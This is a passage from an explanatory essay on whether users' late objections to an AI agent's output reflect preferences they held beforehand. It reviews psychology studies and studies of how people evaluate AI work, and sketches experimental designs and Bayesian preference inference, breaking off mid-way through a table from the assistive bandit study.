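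In a second experiment, 100 people knew they would receive the print they chose. The gap grew by 1.94 places for those who chose after the first ranking but before the second, and by 0.94 for those who chose after both. The one-place difference might be a real effect of choosing, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06).

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof is incorrect as stated, although a version of it holds in a particular case. The art-print experiments do not depend on the proof and show directly that the gap can grow before anyone has chosen.

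Researchers then designed studies that avoid the problem. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 of these studies, with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no sign that unpublished null results explained it. So choosing seems to change preferences by a small to moderate amount. The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. A large preregistered experiment, *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), found no support for it in decisions about risk when participants had a financial incentive.

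An agent can make the selection mistake too. Suppose a user calls two versions of the proposal "about the same", picks the livelier one, and praises lively writing from then on. The user may have slightly preferred the livelier version all along and shown it only when they had to choose, so the agent could be wrong to conclude that the choice created the taste.

### When the agent makes the choice

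Many late objections are to features the user never chose. The team's user asked for a finished document, and the agent chose to give it a uniform voice.

Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, tested whether it matters who chooses. They asked 21 people to rate how happy they would be at each of 80 vacation destinations. The researchers then flashed meaningless symbols on a screen, told participants that these were pairs of destinations shown too quickly to see consciously, and asked them to pick the left or the right one. After each pick, the screen displayed two destinations with a star above the one the participant had supposedly chosen.

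There was nothing to prefer, so these picks could not reveal an existing preference and the selection artifact could not arise. Participants still rated the destinations they had "chosen" higher than before, while their ratings of the rejected destinations did not change.

In two further experiments with 39 other people, a computer made the choice and the participants only pressed a button to confirm which destination it had picked. Their ratings did not change reliably for either the selected or the rejected destinations. Similarly, Brehm's students did not come to like a product more when they received it as a gift.

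Dissonance theory can explain this difference, since people have no need to defend a choice they did not make. Self-perception theory can also explain it. It holds that people learn what they like partly by observing what they choose. Someone who sees that they picked Greece may infer that they like Greece, but they can't infer anything about their own tastes from a computer's pick.

If this applies to agents, a user who picks the uniform version from two options may come to like it more because they picked it. When the agent picks the same version, the user's liking doesn't get this boost, and they may object to a document they would have accepted if they had chosen it themselves. Their objection would then depend partly on who decided, so it would be weak evidence that they had disliked a uniform voice beforehand.

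This conclusion calls for caution because the groups were small, the vacations were imaginary, and the computer chose at random. An agent usually has reasons for its choice and acts on the user's instructions, so the user may feel partly responsible for the result. The effect seems to depend on whether people believe they made the decision, since the participants who came to like their "chosen" destinations more had not really chosen anything. A user who has clicked "approve" on a vague plan may therefore feel that they chose the uniform voice, even if they never considered it.

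### Failing to notice a swapped choice

People can also be wrong about which option they chose. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped some of the chosen photographs for the rejected ones, and asked them to explain their choices. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In many of the other cases, they confidently explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

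*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written text. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one. AI developers use comparisons like these to train language models. For four of the 20 pairs, the next page showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Participants did not point out 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people pointed out none.

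One participant had to choose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that connected the name with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and one of the brightest objects in the night sky. The participant praised this explanation as specific and accurate.

Wu then sorted all 200 justifications by whether their content matched the response the participant had selected or the one on the screen.

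| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Matched the response originally selected | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the swapped response on the screen | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 justifications that matched the swapped response show most clearly that people can produce reasons after the fact. These participants had just rejected a text, then found merits in it because they believed they had chosen it. A user explaining an objection to the proposal may similarly have felt uneasy for reasons they could not identify, looked for a cause in the document and settled on the missing story. The explanation could be correct, but its fluency and detail are not good evidence that it is.

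The participants may still have had preferences. The swap happened after they had chosen, so the experiment tests whether they kept track of their choice, not how they made it. The 69 justifications that matched the original response suggest that many people remembered what they had liked, even though they did not object to what was on the screen. A person without a preference would have had no particular reason to describe the missing text.

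Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the response was not the one they had selected, so complaints about its quality did not count. In a questionnaire afterward, nine people described the manipulation although they had reported no swaps during the task. They may have thought it was a technical error or not worth mentioning.

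The preferences were probably also weak. Participants agreed with earlier raters of the same pairs only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They had no personal stake in the responses and could not see the two side by side again when they wrote their justifications. When researchers used the same trick on answers to moral and political questions, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes. A user who has worked with the same colleagues for years would probably notice if the agent misstated the user's opinion of those colleagues' writing, though perhaps not every time.

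Showing the participants the same pairs again would be a better test of whether they had preferences, although false feedback may alter a preference before the second test. Wu cites studies in which people who had accepted a swapped face later chose it more often, and reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote. So if a user asks only for a finished document and the agent writes "As you asked, I gave the proposal a single voice", the user may not object, and may even come to prefer a single voice and remember having asked for it.

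### Remembering the wrong forecast

A user might say they would like the uniform voice when the agent announces it beforehand, then dislike the result and sincerely remember having had doubts.

Meyvis, Ratner and Levav studied this kind of error in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* (2010). Before the 2005 Super Bowl, students predicted how happy they would be five days after the game if their team lost. After the game, the students reported their happiness and tried to recall their predictions. The researchers analyzed the answers of 19 fans of the losing team. They also asked 73 supporters of John McCain about their feelings toward the result of the 2008 presidential election, both before and after it.

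In another experiment, students predicted how much they would enjoy a jellybean if they ate it after one they liked more, and if they ate it after one they liked less. A month later they ate the jellybeans in both orders. The table shows the average difference in enjoyment that 30 of these students predicted, experienced and recalled predicting.

| Study | Predicted | Experienced | Recalled prediction |
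|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness after a lost Super Bowl, from 1 to 7 | 3.95 | 4.89 | 4.47 |
| Happiness about Obama's victory, from 1 to 9 | 1.89 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Effect of the previous jellybean, on a line | 29.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 |

In each case, people's recalled predictions were more than halfway from their real predictions to what they experienced. With the jellybeans, the shift was almost 90% of the way, so the students forgot most of their error. This resembles hindsight bias, except that people misremember how they expected to feel about an event instead of how likely they thought it was.

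The football fans and McCain's supporters showed an impact bias by exaggerating how bad they would feel. In another study, 40 students predicted how happy they would be at the end of the semester if they made an important purchase. Those who bought the item had overestimated how happy they would be. Students as a group, including those who had not bought anything, later recalled predicting less happiness than they actually had (7.16 instead of 7.99).

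People seem to work out what they must have predicted partly from how they feel now. Meyvis and colleagues tested this by asking 52 students to recall how happy they had expected to be if Obama became the Democratic nominee. Those who listened to a cheerful piece by Mozart while answering recalled an average of 6.75 out of 9, and those who listened to a somber one by Mahler recalled 5.54. A user in a bad mood for unrelated reasons could likewise remember having been more skeptical about the proposal than they were.

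A wish to seem consistent does not explain these errors well. McCain's supporters misremembered their predictions just as much when they had not yet reported their current feelings. The students in the purchase study also misremembered their prediction for the outcome that had not happened, and they had little reason to defend that prediction.

### What "I never wanted that" can show

Given these findings, "I never wanted that" is weak evidence of what a user wanted before seeing the result. A user who had expected to like uniform prose might sincerely say the same thing.

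Suppose that 90% of users who had disliked the idea from the start would say "I never wanted that" after seeing the proposal, compared with 60% of those who had expected to like it. If the agent begins by thinking that the two are equally likely, hearing the sentence should raise the probability that the user had always disliked the idea from 50% to 60%:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows that a statement is informative only if it is much more common among people who had the preference than among people who did not. The same problem affects "I always liked it that way", which a user might say after growing used to a version they once dreaded.

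The user's memory still has some value. The football fans' recalled predictions depended more on their real predictions than on their current happiness, while the jellybean eaters' recalled predictions depended almost entirely on the recent experience. Meyvis and his co-authors suggest that people with strong beliefs about a subject can use those beliefs to reconstruct their earlier prediction. If so, an experienced editor's claim to have always disliked uniform prose deserves more trust than the same claim from someone who had never thought about it.

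A record made beforehand is much better evidence, and it can also help the user. Some of the jellybean students saw their original predictions again before making a similar forecast about ice cream. They reduced the effect they predicted by 31.8 points, compared with 11.9 points for students who had no reminder. An agent could save the user's words, such as "one voice is fine, I'll like it", and show them again before the next proposal. The user might then realize that they had mispredicted their reaction, which they are unlikely to learn if they remember opposing the idea from the start.

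## Objections raised while reviewing AI output, and how to test their origin

Most users don't write down what they want before reading an agent's work, but people who test AI systems often write criteria first, such as "every claim has a source", and check outputs against them. Researchers can compare the criteria people write before and after reading to see new objections appear, without relying on anyone's memory.

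### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied how nine professionals, all of whom had built products with language models, reviewed AI output. They used EvalGen, a tool that turns criteria into automatic checks and keeps the checks that best match the user's own grades. The output came from a language model that had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to settle on criteria for good output, and they graded outputs as good or bad along the way.

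Participants changed their criteria in two ways. They added new ones when they saw a kind of bad output they had not expected, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants required the model to pick out only proper nouns, and at first they failed any output that contained an exception. After reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

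Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift." They describe it as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

The two kinds of drift probably have different origins. An added criterion may express a value the person already held but had not thought of, like the objectives the business students recognized. This explains the change from "all" to "most" less well, because those participants had already considered the question and answered it. Perhaps they had never meant "all" strictly, or perhaps the outputs lowered their standard. Similarly, a user might insist that every section of the proposal keep its author's voice, then settle for most sections after reading three of the agent's attempts.

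The study shows that criteria drift happens but not how common it is. All nine participants had GPT-4 suggest criteria at some point, so some of the standards they revised came from the model. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, much as people who had put a price on one unpleasant noise kept their later prices in proportion to the first.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle even with more time, though no session was long enough to test this. They compare the process to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read students' work.

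Several of the same researchers have since helped build a tool, Attune, around the idea. For *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 practitioners use a language model to score items such as résumés and essays. The practitioners discovered their criteria gradually, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. Attune therefore starts without criteria from the user. It compares items in pairs, scores them, works out criteria from the comparisons, and lets the user edit the result.

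Eight experts who tried Attune quickly trusted the criteria it produced. This is convenient for them, but it makes their standards as hard to trace to a source as the objectives students ticked on a master list.

### Standards fitted to the output

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) separated the two stages more cleanly. Its participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. Each participant read three requests for help, such as one for dietary advice from a woman with Crohn's disease, and spent about ten minutes per request writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI-written answers and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria or adding new ones.

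Some additions corrected the answers. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended them. Dietitians had already named diets to avoid before they saw any answers, so this one was probably applying an existing standard to a new case.

Other additions seemed to copy the answers. Before reading them, the dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting or how easy an answer was to understand. Afterward they wrote an average of 1.4 about formatting and 4.2 about understandability. The teachers went from no formatting criteria to an average of 1.8. Some of the answers used headings and bullet points, and one dietitian now asked for a bulleted list of foods.

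Szymanski and colleagues conclude that criteria drift occurred, but ask whether some of it was overfitting. A machine learning model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it performs poorly on new ones. Participants may likewise have fitted their criteria to the three answers they happened to read. According to work on belief updating that the researchers cite, people who receive the same information tend to change their minds in the same direction, which could explain why the criteria of experts and ordinary users became more alike after both had read the answers.

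The study can't distinguish reminders from overfitting because everyone read the same three answers for each request. The dietitians' criteria would converge whether the bullet points reminded them that layout matters to patients or merely made it seem important.

The study also had no group that tried again without reading any answers. Bond and colleagues' students found more objectives after only a warning, and the dietitians might likewise have thought of some new criteria anyway, especially since the researchers asked them to note what they liked and disliked.

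One could separate these explanations by giving some reviewers answers in bullet points and others the same answers in paragraphs. If each group then demanded the format it had seen, the reviewers probably took their standard from the answers. If both groups asked for bullet points, they more likely already had a view about layout, which either format could bring to mind.

People's standards also depend on how far the work has progressed. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 judgments from 28 creative professionals, who compared AI-generated images, videos and web pages at three stages: early ideas, mockups of a chosen direction, and refinements of a nearly finished design. For advertising images, the share of comments mentioning typography rose from 3% at the first stage to about 34% at the last.

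The designers may have cared about typefaces from the start, since it makes little sense to criticize the lettering on an idea that the client may reject. The requests also changed from stage to stage, and the last ones asked for specific edits, which probably explains part of the increase. Similarly, a user who says nothing about voice when approving an outline may already have a firm view about it that becomes relevant only once there are finished paragraphs.

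As the work neared completion, the professionals agreed more about advertising images but less about landing pages, the pages that visitors to a website see first. Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when everyone's rankings are identical. From the first stage to the last, it rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for advertising images and fell from 0.48 to 0.33 for landing pages. By the last stage, every model was producing landing pages that worked, and the professionals increasingly explained their rankings by personal taste.

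The evaluators' comments suggest that they first ruled out unusable designs, then judged the rest on how well they followed the request, and used visual appeal to decide close calls. This order is tentative because there were only about five evaluators for each type of work, but it would explain why the user's objection to the proposal came so late. If the agent had got the delivery dates wrong, the user would have complained about those and perhaps never mentioned voice. As agents make fewer factual mistakes, a larger share of late objections may concern taste, even if users' tastes stay the same.

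### Pushback and silence

These studies involved people who had agreed to evaluate something. For ordinary work, the largest public record is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Its September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers from more than 700 public projects worked with coding agents. The developers had chosen to publish their logs.

In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, meaning they corrected or rejected the agent's work or reported a failure. The figure was 50% when it included interruptions while the agent was working. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

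Asking more questions would have helped the agent avoid much of this pushback only if users could have answered them, and the counts don't show whether they could. The category "correction" includes users who repeat an instruction, supply missing information, point out a factual error or change their requirements. It would include both a developer who had always wanted a feature and one who had just thought of it. A failure report usually reveals nothing new about preferences, since the developer wanted the program to run from the start.

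The amount of pushback also doesn't show how much of it concerns taste. The rate was 74% both for work on user interfaces, where appearance matters, and for debugging version-control records, where appearance hardly matters. One objection can also count several times if the agent repeatedly fails to address it.

Baumann and colleagues also sorted sessions by how the user behaved. "Mind changers", who redirected the goal partway through, accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code the developer kept, and 8.0% of the others. This definition excludes most cases of late-formed preferences, so the low figures don't show that such preferences are rare. Users who keep the same goal but correct how the agent pursues it are classed as "expert nitpickers" instead. The user who objects to the proposal's voice still wants a finished proposal, so they would count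 as a nitpicker even if they had formed the objection while reading.

Language models assigned all these labels. On 100 messages the researchers had labeled by hand, the model was right about whether a message was pushback 79% of the time, and about the exact category 67% of the time. Baumann and colleagues advise against taking the labels at face value.

The logs help show when one group of objections arose. In about 15% of interruptions, the agent had just finished a plan, a step that made up only 0.1% of all agent actions. These users stopped the agent before it carried out the plan, so the result cannot have caused their objections, though the plan itself could have.

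Users who don't push back may still be unhappy. SWE-chat's logs are saved only when the developer keeps some of the work, so developers who gave up in frustration may be missing from the data. Developers kept a larger share of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything (65%, compared with 56% when they wrote some themselves). Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's code may have been better in those sessions, or the developers may have checked it less carefully.

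*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers invited users of OpenHands, another coding agent, to rate each finished piece of work out of five stars. Only about 5% of interactions received a rating. Users who gave ratings sent more messages, but the agent's failures and the feelings users expressed were similar in rated and unrated sessions. The researchers conclude that users who gave no rating probably met the same problems.

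In one experiment, OpenHands randomly used either Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5. Users rated GPT-5 lower but sent 32% fewer messages in sessions with it, which the researchers interpret as people giving up sooner. Treating fewer messages as a sign of satisfaction would have led OpenHands to choose the model that users rated lower.

A user who forwards the proposal to the client without comment may be pleased with it, may have only skimmed it, or may dislike the voice but not enough to ask for another round of edits. They may also have noticed something odd and kept quiet, as some participants in Wu's swap study did. An agent that records this silence as approval of the uniform voice could repeat the same mistake for months.

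### Answers with no preference behind them

Some objections may not express a preference. If the agent ends its message with "What would you change?", a user with no complaints may feel obliged to name something, such as the voice.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Position* for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's ratings of its responses. They argue that developers should check whether a rating reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. Their scale runs from non-attitudes, which people give because someone asked and which reveal nothing about their values, through constructed preferences, which carry some information, to genuine preferences, which stay much the same over time and across wordings. Mistakes such as misreading the task form a separate category.

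To place a rating on this scale, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks of whether a person answers consistently:

- when they rate the same item at different times
- when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't
- when the options appear in a different order
- when different items involve the same value

They tried the first check on PRISM, a public collection of ratings of AI responses. They found 44 cases where the same person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

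The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the sample contained only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgment of the content. They treated the ratings of "Hello" as non-attitudes because people have little reason to prefer one greeting over another, whereas they could see reasons for both ratings of the answer about West. By this standard, a wavering objection to the proposal's voice would count as a constructed preference, even if the user had criticized the voice only to have something to say.

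The wording check used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request to an AI system is. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

Such errors did not cancel out across many people. The less consistent half of the raters rated the content about 13 points less harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

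This shows that the verdict can depend on whose ratings count, but not that the new verdicts are more accurate. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering the ratings would produce a better model.

They also accept that inconsistent answers can be informative. If a person chooses one response over another in 75% of contexts, it is reasonable to say they weakly prefer it. Similarly, if a user would object to the uniform voice in most but not all ways of displaying the text, the agent should treat the objection as a mild preference rather than ignore it or turn it into a rule.

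### Asking a matched group beforehand

The simplest way to find out whether users had an objection before seeing a result is to ask them beforehand. Asking the same people who will later review the result is risky, because the question may create the preference. Instead, a researcher can randomly split similar users into two groups, ask one group about their preferences, and show the other the result without asking anything first.

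As an invented example, suppose 100 users answer questions before the agent rewrites their proposals. When asked what they want, 15 mention keeping the team's voice. When asked specifically whether they would mind losing it, 40 say yes. Of another 100 users who read the finished document without answering any questions, 60 object to the voice.

The 15 were conscious of the preference. The other 25 who said yes either needed a reminder or formed a view in response to the question. Since 60% object after reading but only 40% expect to mind, at least 20% of users would object after saying they wouldn't. These users either mispredicted their reaction or formed the objection from the result. The share could be higher, because some users who expect to mind may not.

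This test gives proportions for a group, so it can't identify which users belong to the 20%. It also compares reactions to a description with reactions to a document. If the question had included a sample paragraph, more users might have anticipated their objection.

### Recognition lists with decoys

A list can reveal preferences that an open question misses, but people also tick items because they sound sensible. To estimate how often this happens, the list can include decoys, which are plausible items that few people are likely to care about. For the proposal, the list could contain "sounds like our team" along with decoys such as "uses the client's brand colors in the headings".

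Suppose 50% of users tick the item about voice and 20% tick the average decoy. If users without a real preference also tick the item about voice 20% of the time, the share x with a real preference satisfies:

x + 0.2 × (1 − x) = 0.5

This gives x = 0.375, so about 38% of users have the preference, rather than 50%.

If the decoys are less appealing than the item about voice, they will understate how many users tick that item without really caring about it, and the preference will seem more common than it is. Decoys also can't identify users who sincerely adopted the preference when they read the item. Users should complete the list before seeing the result, because seeing a document that obviously lacks the team's voice is likely to prompt them to tick that item.

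### Retesting after a delay

A researcher can also ask users to judge the same document again about a week later. The second time, it is better to change the wording, show the document without the draft beside it, and not mention the earlier response. Otherwise a user may object again just to be consistent.

The overall rate of objections doesn't show whether individual users' objections last, because it can stay the same while different people object each time. Suppose 60 of 100 users object at first. If everyone answered at random with a 60% chance of objecting, about 60 would probably object a week later, but only about 36 of them would be from the original 60. If 54 of the original 60 object again, most of them have a lasting objection.

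The retest is better at showing whether an agent should remember an objection than at showing when the objection began. A user may have formed a lasting objection only during the first reading. An objection that disappears may still have been real, since the user may have got used to the new voice or started to treat the agent's version as their reference point.

### Earlier behavior

The result can't have influenced evidence that predates it, such as a user's history of restoring colleagues' phrasing that an editor had edited out for smoothness.

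Interpreting such behavior also requires knowing how often the user had the opportunity. Restoring three of four smoothed documents suggests a strong preference, but restoring three of forty suggests that something was unusual about those three, perhaps that the editor had introduced errors or the colleague had complained. If the user never restored anything earlier, that is informative only if someone had smoothed the team's prose before and the user had noticed.

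The SWE-chat data suggest that people behave somewhat consistently across sessions. When Baumann and colleagues gave each user the label that fit most of their sessions, it matched an individual session's label 74.5% of the time on average. Some of this agreement is automatic, since each user's label comes from the same sessions. The labels also describe general styles of working, so a user who is always a nitpicker may still object to something new each time.

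### Random assignment to opposite results

The most revealing test is to give people opposite results at random. Suppose an agent finishes the proposal in two versions, one with a uniform voice and one that completes the notes but keeps the original mixed voice. Half of the users receive each version, and nobody knows that the other exists. In this invented example, 70% of users given the uniform version and 60% of those given the mixed version object to the voice.

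Because the assignment was random, both percentages should apply to the whole group of users, apart from chance differences. If everyone had a fixed preference for one version and objected only to the other, the percentages would add up to 100%. They add up to 130%, so some people must object to whichever version they get. To see how many, divide all users into four types:

- a: the share who would object to either version
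- b: the share who would object only to the uniform version
- c: the share who would object only to the mixed version
- d: the share who would object to neither

The results show that a + b = 70% and a + c = 60%, and the four shares add up to 100%. Adding the two results and subtracting the total gives a − d = 30%. Since d can't be negative, at least 30% of users would object to both versions. That share can't exceed 60%, because only 60% object to the mixed version.

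| Type of user | If a is as small as possible | If a is as large as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Would object to either version | 30% | 60% |
| Would object only to the uniform version | 40% | 10% |
| Would object only to the mixed version | 30% | 0% |
| Would object to neither | 0% | 30% |

Users who complain that "it no longer sounds like us" might also have objected to the version with the mixed voice. Some may object to whatever stands out in the document they are given, or feel that a reviewer should find something wrong.

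Other users may dislike both the uniform voice and the mixed one because they want a single voice that keeps the team's best phrases. Their objections to both may still reflect a consistent preference that they held before seeing either version.

Adding a third group helps to tell these users apart. Suppose this group receives a lightly edited version that keeps the best phrases, and only 10% object to its voice. Since at least 30% of users would object to both original versions, at least 20% would reject both originals but accept the light edit. Habitual fault-finding can't explain their objections. They could still have formed their taste while reading, so the test doesn't show that they had it beforehand.

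The test can show that some users would object to both versions, but a total below 100% doesn't show that none would. If 50% had objected to the uniform version and 30% to the mixed one, the total would be 80%, and anywhere from 0% to 30% of users might object to both. Small groups add further uncertainty. With 100 users in each group, the earlier lower limit of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

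An agent usually works for one person and can't show that person each version as if it were the only one. But results from a group can help it interpret a single objection. In the example, 70% of users object to the uniform voice, and at least 30% of all users would object to whichever version they saw. So when a user from this group objects to the uniform voice, the chance that they would also have objected to the mixed voice is at least 30/70, or about 43%. The agent should therefore ask what the user wants instead before restoring the original text.

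## Inferring unstated preferences when some do not yet exist

An agent that could infer a user's preferences before starting would face fewer late objections. Most methods for inferring them assume that an unstated preference already exists and the agent has yet to discover it. That is true of a user who wanted to keep the team's voice and forgot to say so, but not of one who forms that preference while reading the finished proposal.

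### The standard method

Researchers often write θ for the hidden preference. (It is unrelated to the weight θ in Tversky and Simonson's formula.) The agent lists the preferences the user might have and gives each a starting probability. It then observes what the user says and does, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | evidence) = P(evidence | θ) × P(θ) / P(evidence)

P(θ) is the starting probability of a preference, and P(evidence | θ) is the probability that a user with that preference would have said or done what the agent observed. Dividing by P(evidence) makes the results add up to 100%. The agent then chooses the action that is best on average, given these probabilities.

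Suppose the agent thinks a user is equally likely to prefer the team's voice or a uniform one. The user then restores a colleague's sentence that the agent had smoothed. If 60% of users who prefer the team's voice would do this, but only 15% of users who prefer a uniform one, the probability that this user prefers the team's voice rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.15) = 80%.

Many agents follow this pattern without calculating probabilities. According to a survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a personalized agent keeps a representation of the user's preferences, which may be just a paragraph of text. The agent infers this representation from past interactions, feedback and explicit statements, uses it to choose actions, and refines it after seeing the results. In the survey's formulas, the preference is fixed and only the agent's estimate of it changes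 as evidence comes in.

### Two systems that assume fixed preferences

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) shows how well the method can work. Its system, CLIPR, handles requests such as "Get me something to drink with my sandwich", which have several valid answers but only one the user would prefer. CLIPR first uses example requests to identify how the options differ, for instance in temperature or sweetness. It then asks the user about these features and turns the answers into a short list of rules. If its choices later become unusually inaccurate, it can ask again and revise the rules.

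The table shows how often CLIPR chose the preferred option in three sets of household tasks, averaged over four language models.

| Task | CLIPR | Best competing method | No information about preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 83.3% | 82.8% | 50.3% |
| Tidying a house | 47.8% | 44.4% | 28.0% |
| Fetching objects | 67.1% | 60.3% | 30.8% |

In a study with 30 people, CLIPR chose correctly in 84.0% of kitchen scenarios like those it had asked about, compared with 69.5% for the next best method. Almost all participants agreed that CLIPR's rules described their preferences accurately.

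Hyk and Saisubramanian state that they assume preferences are stable while the system is in use, and that their revision procedure "targets elicitation errors, not preference drift". For the results in the table, they wrote a fixed preference profile for each set of tasks and told a language model to play the user without inventing preferences outside that profile. They acknowledge that this tests whether a method can recover a known profile, not whether real people have such profiles.

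The assumption also affects how CLIPR learns. CLIPR revises its rules only if the new ones fit recent decisions at least as well as the old ones. This protects it from misleading answers but could also make it slower to learn a new preference. Suppose a user accepts eight proposals in a uniform voice, then tires of that voice and rejects two more. The old rule, "use one voice", fits the eight acceptances, and the new rule, "keep the team's voice", fits the two rejections. If CLIPR compared the rules on all ten decisions, it would keep the old one.

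Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, also fix the preferences in advance. In their benchmark, one language model plays a user with up to three hidden preferences. A second model, the assistant, asks one question at a time, up to ten in the tasks that involve preferences. A third judges whether the assistant's answer satisfies all the preferences. Success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences. The assistants were small models that newer ones have long surpassed, so the design is now more informative than the scores.

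Tsaknakis and colleagues compare the task to 20 Questions, which is also part of the benchmark. In that game, one player chooses an object before the other asks anything, so every truthful answer narrows the possibilities. But a user who is asked what voice a proposal should have may not have formed a preference yet.

In one of their sample conversations, the simulated user wanted restaurant recommendations for Mumbai and had a single hidden preference, to avoid spicy food. One assistant asked which regional cuisines interested the user, and the user expressed curiosity about the food of Maharashtra. When the assistant asked about particular dishes, the user wanted both vegetarian dishes and seafood. The model playing the user apparently made up these preferences, which were not part of the preset one, because the questions called for an answer.

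The assistant did not find out about spicy food until its fifth question. The judge could ignore the invented answers because it had the list of real preferences, but an agent working for a person has no such list.

### What the method returns when there is no preference

An agent that uses Bayes' rule to infer a user's preference about voice assumes that one of the preferences on its list is correct, so its probabilities add up to 100% even if the user has no preference. If nothing the user said or did bears on voice, the probabilities stay where they started, which may only reflect what most users like. That can be a sensible default, but it isn't knowledge about this user. If the user's answers came from the wording of a question, the agent can become confident in a preference that the wording produced.

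Suppose the agent can ask either "Should this keep the team's voice?" or "Should this have one consistent voice?" The table gives invented probabilities that each kind of user would say yes to each question.

| User | "Keep the team's voice?" | "One consistent voice?" |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the team's voice | 90% | 20% |
| Prefers a uniform voice | 20% | 90% |
| Has no preference yet | 80% | 80% |

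An agent that considers only the two firm preferences and thinks they are equally likely becomes 82% sure that the user prefers the team's voice after one "yes" to the first question (0.9 / 1.1). Suppose it asks the same question before the next two proposals, and the user says yes again to be consistent. If the agent treats the three answers as independent evidence, it becomes almost 99% sure, although the second and third may have added no information.

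If the agent asks the second question instead and the user again says yes, the two preferences are equally likely once more. The agent might decide to gather more evidence, but more questions cannot uncover a preference the user has not formed.

Adding the third kind of user to the list changes this conclusion. If all three are equally likely at first, then after a "yes" to both questions their relative weights are:

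- Prefers the team's voice: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- Prefers a uniform voice: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- Has no preference yet: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

The weights add up to 1, so there is a 64% chance that the user has no preference yet, and the agent should not turn either answer into a rule. The agent could still be wrong to think the user has no preference, because a user who wants a single voice that keeps the team's best phrases would also say yes to both questions. Offering that as a third version would help the agent find out.

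### Users who learn their tastes from outcomes

Some users have a definite taste but need experience to find out what it is. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a row of slot machines whose average payouts the human does not know. In each round, the human names a machine, but a robot decides which one to play. The human sees the payout, but the robot sees only which machines the human names. Similarly, an agent sees which version of a proposal the user asks for next, but not how much the user liked the last one.

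Chan and colleagues simulated people with five learning strategies, each playing 50 rounds on four machines. Each payout was worth one point. The table shows how many points the robot's help added or subtracted.

| How the simulated person chose | Robot knew how the person was learning | Robot assumed the person already knew the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best machine so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
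| Same machine after a win, another after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each machine as often as it seemed likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favored machines that might turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

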